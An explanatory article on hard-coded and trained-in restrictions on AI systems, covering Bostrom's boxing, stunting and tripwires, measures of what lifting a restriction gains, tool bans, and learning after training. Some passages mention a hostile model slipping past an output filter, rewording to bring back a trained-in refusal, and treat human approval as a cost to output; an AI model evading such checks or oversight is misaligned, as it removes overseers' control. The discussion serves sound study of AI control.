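# Built-in restrictions on AI systems and what removing them changes

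## What counts as a hard-coded restriction

A hard-coded restriction on an AI system is a limit enforced by the system's design, or by the software and hardware around it, regardless of what the system has learned to do. An example is a timer that stops a program after ten minutes. A trained-in restriction is a limit the system keeps because training shaped its behaviour, such as a chatbot's learned refusal to recommend drug doses. Developers often use both in the same product, for reasons that include safety, cost and the law. Either kind can reduce what the system can do, but how severe a restriction looks rarely shows how much it will affect a particular task.

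### A restricted assistant

An online shop might use a language model to answer questions on its customer-service page. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token at a time according to these probabilities. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. In this shop the weights are frozen, meaning they don't change during use, so every customer gets the same network.

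By itself, the network only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffold gives the model the customer's message and a list of permitted tools: look up an order, search the help pages, and refund up to 50 dollars. When the model's output names a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop makes the network and scaffold together an agent, a system that repeatedly takes in observations and picks actions to complete a task. The agent's policy π is the rule that picks the actions. It gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a, given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Each conversation is one episode, a bounded run after which the scaffold wipes the history and starts over.

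Two more limits apply. The model can take into account only so much text at once, say 100,000 tokens. This is its context window, and the scaffold drops the oldest part of any conversation that outgrows it. A separate filter also checks each answer before it reaches the customer and holds back any that contains another customer's address. (Some systems use a fallback here, passing the flagged request to a less capable model.)

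A restriction is hard-coded, rather than trained-in, if it would stay in force after the developer swapped in quite different weights, even weights trained to cheat the shop. The 50-dollar ceiling would, because the scaffold checks the sum. A line in the model's instructions such as "offer each customer one refund only" would not, even though a programmer typed it in by hand, because only the model's learned habit of following instructions enforces it. The filter is a less clear case because it is often a neural network itself, with errors of its own, and a hostile model might produce wordings that slip past it. It still counts as hard-coded with respect to the assistant, since the assistant's policy does not decide whether the filter runs or what happens to an answer it catches. The term describes where in the system a limit is located, and a hard-coded limit can still be circumvented.

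### Learning, self-modification, running time, action

The assistant's frozen weights limit its learning. It can still adapt within a conversation because its input includes the earlier messages, so a customer who gives her shoe size in the first message need not repeat it in the fifth. None of this adaptation carries over to the next conversation. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, which treats AI as a collection of services, separates learning from competence and counts the ability to learn as a capability in its own right. On this view, freezing the weights leaves the model with every skill it has but removes one way to gain new ones.

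Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, scaffold or learning rule. Ordinary weight updates under a fixed rule are learning. A film recommender that updates its weights every night, by a rule its engineers wrote, learns without modifying itself. An agent with frozen weights and write access to its own scaffold could modify itself without learning, for example by adding a tool to its list. The shop's AI assistant can do neither, but its engineers can give it a new tool, which fits Drexler's point that new capabilities do not require self-modification. Another AI system could also do the engineers' work and design a successor system, a new AI that it wholly or partly creates.

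A scaffold may limit running time by ending every episode after ten minutes or forty steps. Limits on memory, such as the context window, also count as hard-coded restrictions, as do limits on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers consequences. These limits cap how much time, memory and planning the agent can apply to one task, whatever actions it can take.

The tool list and the filter shrink the set of actions that can take effect, and the policy chooses among those that remain. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, examines an extreme case, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. It argues that controlling even this kind of AI presents considerable challenges. The shop could bring its assistant close to this design by deleting the refund tool.

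One measure can fall under two of these headings. For example, if the scaffold is an ordinary file on the shop's server, taking away the agent's tool for writing files removes some of its actions and also its way of modifying itself.

### Absent, blocked and trained-in

Suppose the shop's assistant fails to help three customers and gives them all much the same apology. One wrote in a language that barely appeared in the training text. Another asked the assistant to change a delivery address. The third asked how much of a painkiller a six-year-old may take.

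The model lacks the ability to write in the rare language, and changing the scaffold won't add it; the developer would have to train the model further or use another one. The ability to change the address is present but blocked from outside. Given a description of the shop's database, the model would very likely produce a correct command, but the scaffold has no tool to run it. Once the engineers add the tool, the assistant can change addresses without any change to the model's weights. The painkiller answer shows a trained-in restriction. The model learned the dose from medical text early in training, and later training made it very unlikely to give it. Because nothing outside the model blocks the answer, different wording or a little more training may bring it back.

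A developer who mistakes a trained-in refusal for a missing ability will think the system is safer than it is. If the ability is missing but the developer thinks it is only blocked, they will remove a restriction and the system still won't be able to do the task.

The apology and any single failure are both poor evidence of which case applies. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ordinary reasons a model may miss one test item: random instability in its output, ambiguous wording, or a mistake in the software that reads the answer. The paper therefore locates capability in a stable pattern across a group of items that share the same structured conditions, which it calls a capability slice. By this standard, the shop would need to try a batch of address changes, or of messages in the rare language, before concluding anything.

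A batch of attempts yields a success rate, but counting an ability as absent also requires a cutoff for that rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models with rewards that a program can check, sorts tasks by the model's chance of solving them within a fixed computing budget. If the chance is below ε, a bound close to zero, success is effectively impossible under the current weights. If it is above a higher bound, δ, the model solves the task reliably rather than by lucky guesses. Results vary widely for tasks between the two bounds.

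This definition depends heavily on the budget. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will almost always fail on a single try. Given 50,000 independent tries and a way to recognise a right answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99 percent. When a model seems to lack an ability under a tight limit on running time, that limit may be the only obstacle.

Intervention gives better evidence than observation. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as the probability of success under a stated intervention on the task's prerequisites. The tester measures the model with no prerequisites supplied, then with correct ones, then with false ones. For example, if a model fails a question about a chart on its own but succeeds when given the correct readings, it misread the chart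 but its reasoning was sound. False readings test robustness, because they may lower the model's score below its unaided level or may still guide it despite being wrong.

A tester can use the same procedure for restrictions by lifting one, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring again. If the success rate jumps, the restriction was blocking an ability that the system already had. If the rate doesn't change, the ability may be absent, suppressed by training, or also blocked by another restriction. The tester then has to try rewordings, further training, or other removals to find out which.

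### Bostrom's stunting

The idea of making an AI safe by making it less able is older than assistants of this kind. Its best-known statement is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. He treats this as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics. For example, a person who hires a buyer to find a house cannot see how hard the buyer looked, and the buyer mostly wants the fee. A developer is in the same position with an advanced AI, and according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, Bostrom does not think the developer can rely on watching how it behaves. That leaves two kinds of remedy, which the EA Forum's short reference entry *Capability control method* distinguishes as restricting what an AI can do and restricting what it wants to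 do. Bostrom calls the second motivation selection.

Nick Bostrom lists four methods of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Boxing reduces the system's contact with the world. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that this can mean sealing the system in a container, perhaps with a Faraday cage in case it sends radio signals by shuffling electrons in its processors, or limiting its output to "yes" and "no". Stunting handicaps the system itself, for example with slow hardware, a small memory or limited data. A tripwire shuts the project down when the system tries to breach its container, shows a new ability or undergoes a suspicious internal change.

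Incentive methods fit awkwardly among these restrictions because they leave every action open to the AI and only give it reason to avoid some of them. In Bostrom's main example, the AI is rewarded with secret number sequences that humans hand out one at a time. The first brings 99 percent of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second brings 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. If disobeying carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next sequence and obeying carries a risk below 1 percent, the AI does best to obey, because the distant future offers too little utility to justify the extra risk. Danaher reasonably finds the category confusing, since it overlaps with motivation selection.

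*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) separates external constraints on a system's behaviour from safety by internal design, placing confinement in the first group and Oracle AI in the second. Hard-coded restrictions fall into both groups, since a tool list is outside the model and a context window is inside it.

Bostrom argues that stunting an AI system poses a dilemma. Developers who stunt it too much end up with ordinary "dumb" software, but if they stunt it too little, it can overcome its handicaps and become dangerous again. The right degree is hard to find because people are bad at judging what a very capable system could do with the little they leave it. Danaher gives the example of an AI that is allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry. Those facts might imply others about the wider world, or bear on other fields in ways nobody yet understands,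 and a strong enough reasoner might work out a lot with no data at all.

The dilemma is most severe if ability is a single quantity. *Superintelligence 13* asks whether stunting an AI by the right amount gets easier or harder if it has many separate abilities, each at its own level. One reader thought it would be harder, by analogy with stimulants, which speed up the whole human mind and bring unwanted effects along with the wanted ones. Another thought it would be easier, since a developer could limit each skill, input and output separately. Neither had a system to try it on. Bostrom's argument is about machines that did not exist in 2014, but people can test how far a given weaker system can overcome a given handicap.

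*Superintelligence 13* also raises an objection that applies to boxing, stunting and tripwires alike. These methods may only delay the problem, because a less careful developer will build an unrestricted AI that overtakes the restricted one. The guide also gives reasons to doubt this objection. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Danaher describes similar pressure inside a single project, where sponsors may not accept losing the functions that a box removes, and developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep halting their work. The strength of this pressure depends on how much ability the restriction removes.

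### The gain from removal

That cost can be a number. For a restriction R, a system S and a task T with a stated score, the gain from removal is

G(R; S, T) = score of S on T without R − score of S on T with R,

with everything else held equal. If the score is a success rate, this is the difference between two probabilities of the kind that *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* defines, one under the intervention "R off" and one under "R on". The phrase about everything else carries much of the weight. A shop that compares last year's assistant with this year's, which has more tools and also a better model, has not measured what the tools are worth.

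In an invented example, the shop replays 1,000 old requests and counts how many the assistant settles correctly. With all its restrictions, the assistant settles 810. Without the 50-dollar ceiling it settles 814, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, because few customers ask for more than 50 dollars. With a tool for changing addresses it settles 890, a gain of 8 points. Without the filter it settles 803, a loss of 0.7 points, because an answer that gives away a stranger's address counts as a failure.

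A restriction is binding on a task if it rules out something that would help the system do better, and slack if it rules out nothing useful. The missing address tool is binding on these requests, but it would be slack on a batch of questions only about fabric care. A binding restriction can hurt performance much less when there is a substitute, meaning another permitted way to get the same result. If the help pages had a form where customers could change their own addresses, the assistant could send them there, and adding the tool would help less.

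The measure also makes Bostrom's dilemma testable. A developer who wants a safe and useful system needs a restriction with a small gain from removal on useful tasks and a large one on dangerous tasks. Bostrom's worry is that with stunting the two gains rise and fall together, so any limit strong enough to matter on the dangerous tasks also makes the system worse at the useful ones. Whether they do depends on the restriction, the system and the tasks, so the gain from removal has to be measured separately for each combination.

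## When removing a restriction raises what a system can achieve

Removing a restriction can make a system perform worse, as it did when the shop's assistant ran without its filter. An assistant that left strangers' addresses out of its answers without the filter would have lost nothing. Removing a restriction cannot lower the best achievable score as long as every policy available before is still available and still earns the same score. A real system may still do worse, either because it fails to find the best policy or because people treat it differently once the restriction is gone.

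### Set inclusion

Let Π_R be the set of policies that a system could carry out under a restriction R, and let Π be the set it could carry out without R. Lifting R adds policies and takes none away, so Π contains all of Π_R. If V(π) is the average score of policy π on some task, then

max V(π) over Π ≥ max V(π) over Π_R.

The best policy in Π_R is also in Π, so the best score in Π is at least as high. The two scores are equal when the restriction is slack, meaning that Π_R already contains one of the best policies in Π.

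Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a version of this proof. A tool AI supplies information for humans to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. An agent AI can always choose only to supply information, as a tool AI does. It therefore does at least as well as a tool AI, and can do better where acting helps. Gwern calls the proof trivial and attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn not to act where acting is useless. It also needs a long enough time horizon to benefit from exploration, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know.

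Both conditions are about finding the best policy, which the inequality assumes has already been found. The inequality also doesn't give the size of the gain, which usually matters more to a developer than its sign.

### The value of one more unit

Many restrictions are numerical limits, such as forty steps or 50 dollars, so a developer can ask how much one more unit would help. Suppose a coding agent may make three attempts at each problem, and tests show whether a program is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^k.

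| Cap on attempts | Success rate (%) | One more attempt adds (points) | Removing the cap adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 10.2 | 51.2 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A cap of 20 is still binding, strictly speaking, but almost nothing depends on it.

The figures hold only if the attempts are independent and the problems are equally hard. An average success rate of 0.2 could also mean that the agent always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Removing a cap of one attempt would then not raise the success rate. Unless the agent learns from its failed attempts, the success rates in the table are the highest that this average allows.

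Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. For agents, the usual setting is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. The constrained version also gives actions a cost, such as time or money, and sets a limit b on the average total cost. The best achievable score is then a function of the limit:

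V*(b) = the highest average reward of any policy whose average cost is at most b.

The shadow price is the rate at which V*(b) rises with b. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, by Beutler and Ross, solved an early problem of this kind with a Lagrange multiplier. The method removes the limit and subtracts a price λ from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. At the right price, the agent maximizes this reduced reward by staying within the old limit. If the limit was slack, the right price is zero.

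*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of the pattern of shrinking gains in the table. It shows that V*(b) is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds at most as much as the one before. The proof combines policies. Suppose one policy is best with a budget of 10 and another with a budget of 30. A third policy can always take each action in each state as often as the first two do on average. It uses a budget of 20 and earns the average of their scores, so the best score at 20 is at least that high.

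This result depends on the limit being an average. Suppose a repair takes exactly ten steps. If the scaffold caps each episode separately, raising the cap from one step to nine gains nothing, and raising it to ten lets the agent finish the repair. If the limit applied only to the average over many episodes, an agent with an average budget of five steps could finish half the repairs and skip the rest, and each added step up to the tenth would be worth the same. Step caps and timers usually apply to each episode separately, so a developer who loosens one slightly and sees no change can't conclude that it is slack.

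Even an average limit may have no single shadow price. If the average budget is exactly ten steps, removing one step loses a tenth of the repairs, but adding one gains nothing. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) finds that in problems with kinks like this one, a Lagrange multiplier gives only an upper bound on the gain from relaxing the limit. Here any multiplier between zero and a tenth of a repair per step would fit, although the true gain is zero. A drop in the score when a limit is tightened is therefore poor evidence that loosening the limit would help.

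*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds shadow prices of this kind into a question-answering system. The system searches a large network of facts and passes what it finds to a language model that writes the answer. It has separate budgets for changes to the collected facts, search steps and tokens passed to the model, and training sets a shadow price for each. Tightening the step budget made the system faster with little or no loss of accuracy, so the shadow price of a step was close to zero over that range. However, shifting budget from longer reasoning within each step to more interaction with the network raised accuracy at the same number of tokens.

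A ban on a tool can't be adjusted by degrees, so a tester can only compare the system's performance with and without the ban. *Eta Given Delta* (Iskandar and Gamez, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that repair faulty software, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25 tasks. The agents could search the software's logs, the developers' chat and a list of known issues. Without the chat and issue list, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nine tasks instead of eight, and Gemini still solved nine. Without the logs as well, they solved six and five. The ban on the chat and issue list was therefore slack, while the further ban on the logs was binding and lowered the two models' success rates by 12 and 16 percentage points.

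These gaps are only three or four tasks, too few to show how large the true drop in performance is, although a second run gave consistent results. Iskandar and Gamez also removed the logs only after removing the other two sources. If developers had pasted error messages into their chat, losing the logs might have made less difference to an agent that still had the chat.

### Limits that act together

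Suppose a research project spends 40 percent of its time on thinking and 60 percent on experiments, one after the other. If a share f of the work runs s times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This formula is Amdahl's law. Speeding up the thinking tenfold gives 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56 times the output. Speeding up the experiments tenfold gives 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17 times, and speeding up both gives 10 times. Even instant thinking would give only 1.67 times the output if the experiments stayed slow. A limit on how fast an AI system thinks can therefore seem hardly worth lifting while experiments are slow, even though lifting it once they are ten times faster would raise output from 2.17 to 10 times the original, a factor of 4.6.

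A tester can measure this effect as the interaction between two restrictions A and B:

I = G(A and B) − G(A) − G(B),

where G(A and B) is the gain from removing both. With output at 1 to begin with, the gains in the example are 0.56 for thinking, 1.17 for experiments and 9 for both, so the interaction is about 7.3. Most of the joint gain would be invisible to anyone who lifted one restriction at a time.

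In the extreme case, removing any one restriction seems to have no effect. An assistant might be unable to settle a long contract dispute because the papers don't fit in its context window and a timer stops it before it could finish reading them. Enlarging the window or extending the timer alone wouldn't help, but doing both would let it do the job. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since five restrictions, each either on or off, give 32 combinations.

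Gwern applies Amdahl's law to one common restriction, the rule that a human must approve what the system does. If approval accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. The rule limits output more as the rest of the system gets faster. For example, if an agent takes 90 minutes to do a job and a human takes 10 minutes to approve it, dropping the approval raises output by 11 percent. If a later agent does the job in 10 minutes, dropping the approval doubles output, and if the agent needs only one minute, output rises elevenfold. A measurement of how much the rule limits output therefore goes out of date as agents get faster.

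Human approval may add less to the quality of decisions over the same period. In advanced chess, a human and a chess program play as a team. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human partners at first improved play, for instance by choosing among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, by this account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

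Amdahl's law takes the amounts of thinking and experimentation as fixed, so estimates based on it can overstate or understate how much a restriction limits output. If faster thinking let the researchers plan well enough to halve their experiments, output would rise to 2.9 times its original level instead of 1.56 times.

### Substitutes

When two banned routes lead to the same result, lifting either ban brings the whole gain, and lifting the other as well adds nothing. The interaction between the bans is therefore negative. For the same reason, a single ban does little to reduce what a system can achieve if the system has a good substitute. Using the substitute doesn't evade the restriction, because the developer has left that route open.

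Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, tested how well ready-made tools substitute for writing code. They asked language models questions about tables of data, such as the highest water use per person recorded for Japan. In one setting, a model could write any Python program to find the answer. In the other, it could not write code to be run and had to call tools one at a time from a list of 100, such as "filter_rows" and "get_mean". The ban was for security, because a program that a model writes freely may leak or corrupt the data. Three of the 15 models, whose names include their size in billions of weights, answered the following percentages of questions correctly:

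| Model | Easy, free code | Easy, tools only | Hard, free code | Hard, tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

On easy questions, the ban on code lowers the largest model's score by 1.5 points and the smallest model's by 67. The tools are a good substitute for code only if the model can combine them. On hard questions, the smallest model loses only 6 points because it could rarely answer them even with code. The mid-sized model loses 39, more than the largest. A restriction can therefore have little effect on either a very capable model or a very weak one, and the unrestricted score shows which kind it is.

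Models struggle to answer hard questions through tools because these questions take so many calls, about 16 on average for the better models. If each call went right 98 percent of the time and the model never recovered from an error, a chain of three calls would succeed 94 percent of the time and a chain of 16 only 72 percent. Working out what to do is apparently a smaller part of the problem. When Karthikeyan K and colleagues showed gpt-oss-120b a correct program and five rows of the table but still required it to use the tools, its score on hard questions rose only from 69.6 to 74.9.

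Other restrictions contributed to the loss. The scaffold stopped work on each hard question after 40 turns, and gpt-oss-120b reached this cap on 15 percent of them. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a higher cap might have reduced the measured loss from banning code. The comparison also favours code in two ways. Only the models writing code saw five rows of the table, and the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five programs by other models ran and all agreed. On an ordinary set of questions, the ban could well reduce performance less.

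If a model can get the same answer without a restricted method, the restriction may still be useful, depending on whether the danger lies in the method or the answer. In *InData*, the danger comes from running unvetted code, so a model that reaches the same answer with vetted tools is useful and safer. If the answer itself were dangerous, for instance because it identified a patient, any good substitute for the restricted method would weaken the protection.

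### More options than the system can handle

A system that has to learn which of its options is best must try them, and it earns less reward when it tries bad ones. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. On each of T trials, a learner picks one of K options and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends on the option. Its regret is the expected total reward from always picking the best option, minus the expected total from its own choices.

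If the best option beats the others by an average of Δ per trial, the learner needs roughly 1/Δ² trials of each option to detect this difference despite the noise. It therefore loses about K/Δ in reward while testing K options. If it never finds the best option, it instead loses about TΔ over T trials. The two losses are equal when Δ = √(K/T), and both are then √(KT). Up to a constant factor, this is the lowest regret that any learning method can guarantee for every possible set of options.

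Over 1,000 trials, the formula gives a regret of about 100 with 10 options and about 316 with 100 options. In this worst case the 90 extra options cost the learner about 216 units of reward, so they are worth having only if the best of them raises the average reward by more than about 0.22 per trial. Over 100,000 trials, a rise of about 0.02 is enough. These figures give a rough size to Gwern's second condition, that the horizon must be distant enough to pay for the exploration. (A shorter planning horizon can help a learner for a related reason.)

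The set-inclusion argument still holds, because the learner could ignore the 90 new options and do as well as before. But it has to learn to ignore them, and a developer who already knows they should be ignored can help by removing them.

A language model with frozen weights must choose among the options its scaffold offers, and it can choose badly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gave models tools for simple problems they could already solve unaided. Gemini 3's average score fell by 11.49 percent, which the paper attributes to the extra text the tool calls added to the model's context. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), success rates fell for several of the four models tested as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

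Long lists of tools also take up space in the context window, so removing a limit on tools can make the context window the binding restriction. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens with the model Qwen3-MAX, and a response took over 100 seconds. As tool descriptions filled more of the context, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent.

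A longer list of tools doesn't hurt every model. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 performed consistently with anything from 10 to 128 tools, the most its provider allowed, and Qwen3 did so up to about 50, where its context window ran out. The extra tools were a random sample, which probably made them easy to rule out. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that going from 100 to 500 tools brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. It attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two calculators for the same quantity with slightly different assumptions. If both papers are right, how easily a model can tell the tools apart matters more than how many there are.

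The effect also depends on the model's ability. Karthikeyan K and colleagues repeated their test with only the tools that appeared in a known solution to each question. On easy questions, xLAM-2-1b, a small model specialised in calling tools, rose from 11.1 to 42.8 percent, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 98.3 to 92.0. The short list also revealed which tools to use, so the small model's gain isn't due to the shorter list alone. The large model did worse despite the same hint, probably because it had lost some substitute tools.

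### Trust in a system that cannot do something

The set-inclusion argument assumes that a policy earns the same score with or without the restriction. This can be false when other people are involved, because they may react to what a system could do as well as to what it does. For instance, a bargainer sometimes gains from being unable to make larger concessions. If the shop's customers know that its assistant cannot refund more than 50 dollars, they have no reason to spend an hour pressing it for 80.

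Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that limits can be useful well beyond bargaining. In one of her examples, a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once they reach town. A driver who expects him to break the promise won't take him, so he would be better off if he couldn't break it. She adds that people trust each other partly because they can't fully control their faces, and because someone who has been kind for five years would find it hard to become a different person. An AI system that could adopt and drop any manner at will would give people neither of these reasons to trust it.

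Her example of an accountant shows how the loss arises. A firm may prefer a human accountant to a very capable AI system if it can trust only the human to be unable to hack its accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor offers the firm an AI accountant. The restricted version cannot break into the firm's accounts, and its work is worth 5 to the firm after the fee. The unrestricted version is worth 8 if it is honest, because it also finds holes in the firm's security, but it costs the firm 100 if it steals. The firm puts the chance of theft at 10 percent. Its expected value from the unrestricted version is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100, or −2.8, which is less than the 0 it gets by turning down the offer.

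| Version on offer | Expected value to the firm if it accepts | Firm's choice | Fee the vendor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot break into the accounts | 5 | accept | 2 |
| Can break into the accounts | −2.8 | decline | 0 |

The vendor loses its fee of 2 if it removes the restriction, even if the unrestricted system would have been honest. The system can still follow the honest policy, but the vendor no longer earns anything from it because the firm cannot tell it from the dishonest one.

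The result depends on how likely the firm thinks theft is. If the unrestricted version were the only one available, the firm would accept it as long as it put the chance of theft below about 7.4 percent. If it could choose between the two versions, it would prefer the unrestricted one only below about 2.8 percent. Better evidence about the system's behaviour would therefore reduce the value of the restriction, and a firm that could be sure the system was honest would not need the restriction at all.

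Grace gives examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how often this effect outweighs the usefulness of the lost ability. She adds that she knows of no situation in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off less capable. The bandit learner may be such a case, since it has nobody to deal with and can still lose reward when it has more options. Her claim holds for a creature that loses nothing by ignoring extra options.

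The restriction gives the firm reason to trust the vendor only if the firm can check it. If the vendor could secretly restore the missing ability, a careful firm would value the restricted version at −2.8 as well.

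## Limits on learning after training

A language model samples its output from a probability distribution π_θ(· | c), which depends on its weights θ and on the text c in its context window. Experience can change what the model does by changing either one. Freezing the weights fixes θ, but c can still change. A customer with a copy of the model can check that its weights are frozen by comparing the file with last month's.

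### What a frozen model can still learn

The shop's assistant can learn rules as well as facts within a conversation, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a clerk shows the assistant three product codes with their meanings and then asks about a fourth. The model draws its answer from π_θ(· | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x₄), where each x is a code and each y is its meaning. It may well work out the coding scheme and answer correctly.

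When the conversation ends, the scaffold wipes the context c, and the next clerk has to explain the codes again. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. The information is lost because the weights are frozen and the context is wiped, and a developer can remove either restriction. A scaffold can remove the second without changing the weights by saving notes or past conversations and putting them back into the context.

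*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a system after its nth experience by the pair (θₙ, sₙ), where θ is its weights and s is its context or stored memory. In-context learning can change s but leaves θ fixed (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ). Test-time training trains the system on inputs that arrive during use, usually by changing θ. Continual learning is the broader aim of improving from successive experiences while keeping useful earlier knowledge.

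### Why developers freeze weights

One reason developers limit learning after training is that further training often works badly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that new data usually has either too much effect on a trained network or too little. Developers with a lot of new data therefore tend to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. Retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars.

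Testing is another reason to keep a model's weights fixed after release, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers it more important than the cost of computing. A released model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one exact set of weights. If a vendor let the weights change separately for each of 1,000 customers, it would have 1,000 models to test, and each model's results would be out of date after its next update. The vendor would also be less sure that each model's trained-in restrictions still held.

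### Training on one problem

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) unfroze a model's weights for one puzzle at a time. The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and each shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

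For a puzzle with four example pairs, the method makes a practice puzzle by hiding one pair and keeping the other three as examples. The hidden pair's input becomes the question and its output the answer. Hiding each pair in turn gives four practice puzzles, and rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids gives up to 250. The method then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network, on these puzzles. The adapted model answers the real puzzle, and the method starts again from the original weights for the next one.

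The researchers first trained a model with one billion weights on similar puzzles. It then solved 5 percent of 80 ARC puzzles without the updates and 29 percent with them. It had the example pairs in its context both times, so in-context learning was a poor substitute for training here. However, much of the gain depended on human knowledge of the puzzles. Without the rotations and other transformations, the number of solved puzzles fell by 55 percent. Test-time training also raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks where the researchers used no such knowledge.

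*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies the idea to open research problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on the single problem it has to solve, using reinforcement learning to reward better attempts. It set records on a mathematical problem posed by Erdős, on removing noise from single-cell data, and on code for graphics chips, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The graphics-chip code ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Earlier systems such as AlphaEvolve searched for solutions with a frozen model. But the new records don't measure how much training the model on each problem helped, because the earlier record-holders may have used a different model or amount of computing.

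### Writing facts into the weights

An assistant that serves the same shop for a year would need updates that last. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. The model lists implications of a passage, trains an adapter on them, and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. An outer training loop rewards lists that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful lists.

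Allowing the model to update its weights helped very little until it had suitable material to train on. The frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly, and training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 percent. Adding the model's own implications raised it to 39.7 percent. After the outer loop had improved those implications, the model reached 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent it reached with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

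The gain of 14.3 points also depends on withholding the passage from the model. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the frozen model could understand in context, so a scaffold that looked up the right passage would probably have done better than the updates. On ARC, their method had a success rate of 72.5 percent, compared with 0 for in-context learning. That figure comes from 40 attempts at eight puzzles, selected because test-time training could solve them.

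The method is slow, since training and testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds. The model also showed catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what old training stored. When the researchers updated it on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), from Google Research, moves new knowledge from short-term memory into new weights, leaving the old ones intact. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a test in which a model learned a series of unfamiliar languages for translation and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while models using ordinary fine-tuning and in-context methods forgot them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models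 twenty facts in sequence and found that a model can recite a new fact more easily than it can use it. Training on varied examples helped more than repetition.

Models that learn new facts after training still have trouble with exact figures. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that trains models on articles and questions about invented events of the 2030s. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67 percent of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 63.32 percent with one of the best rival updating methods. But the updated models sometimes got numbers wrong, such as the wind speed of a hurricane, and looking up such figures in a database worked better.

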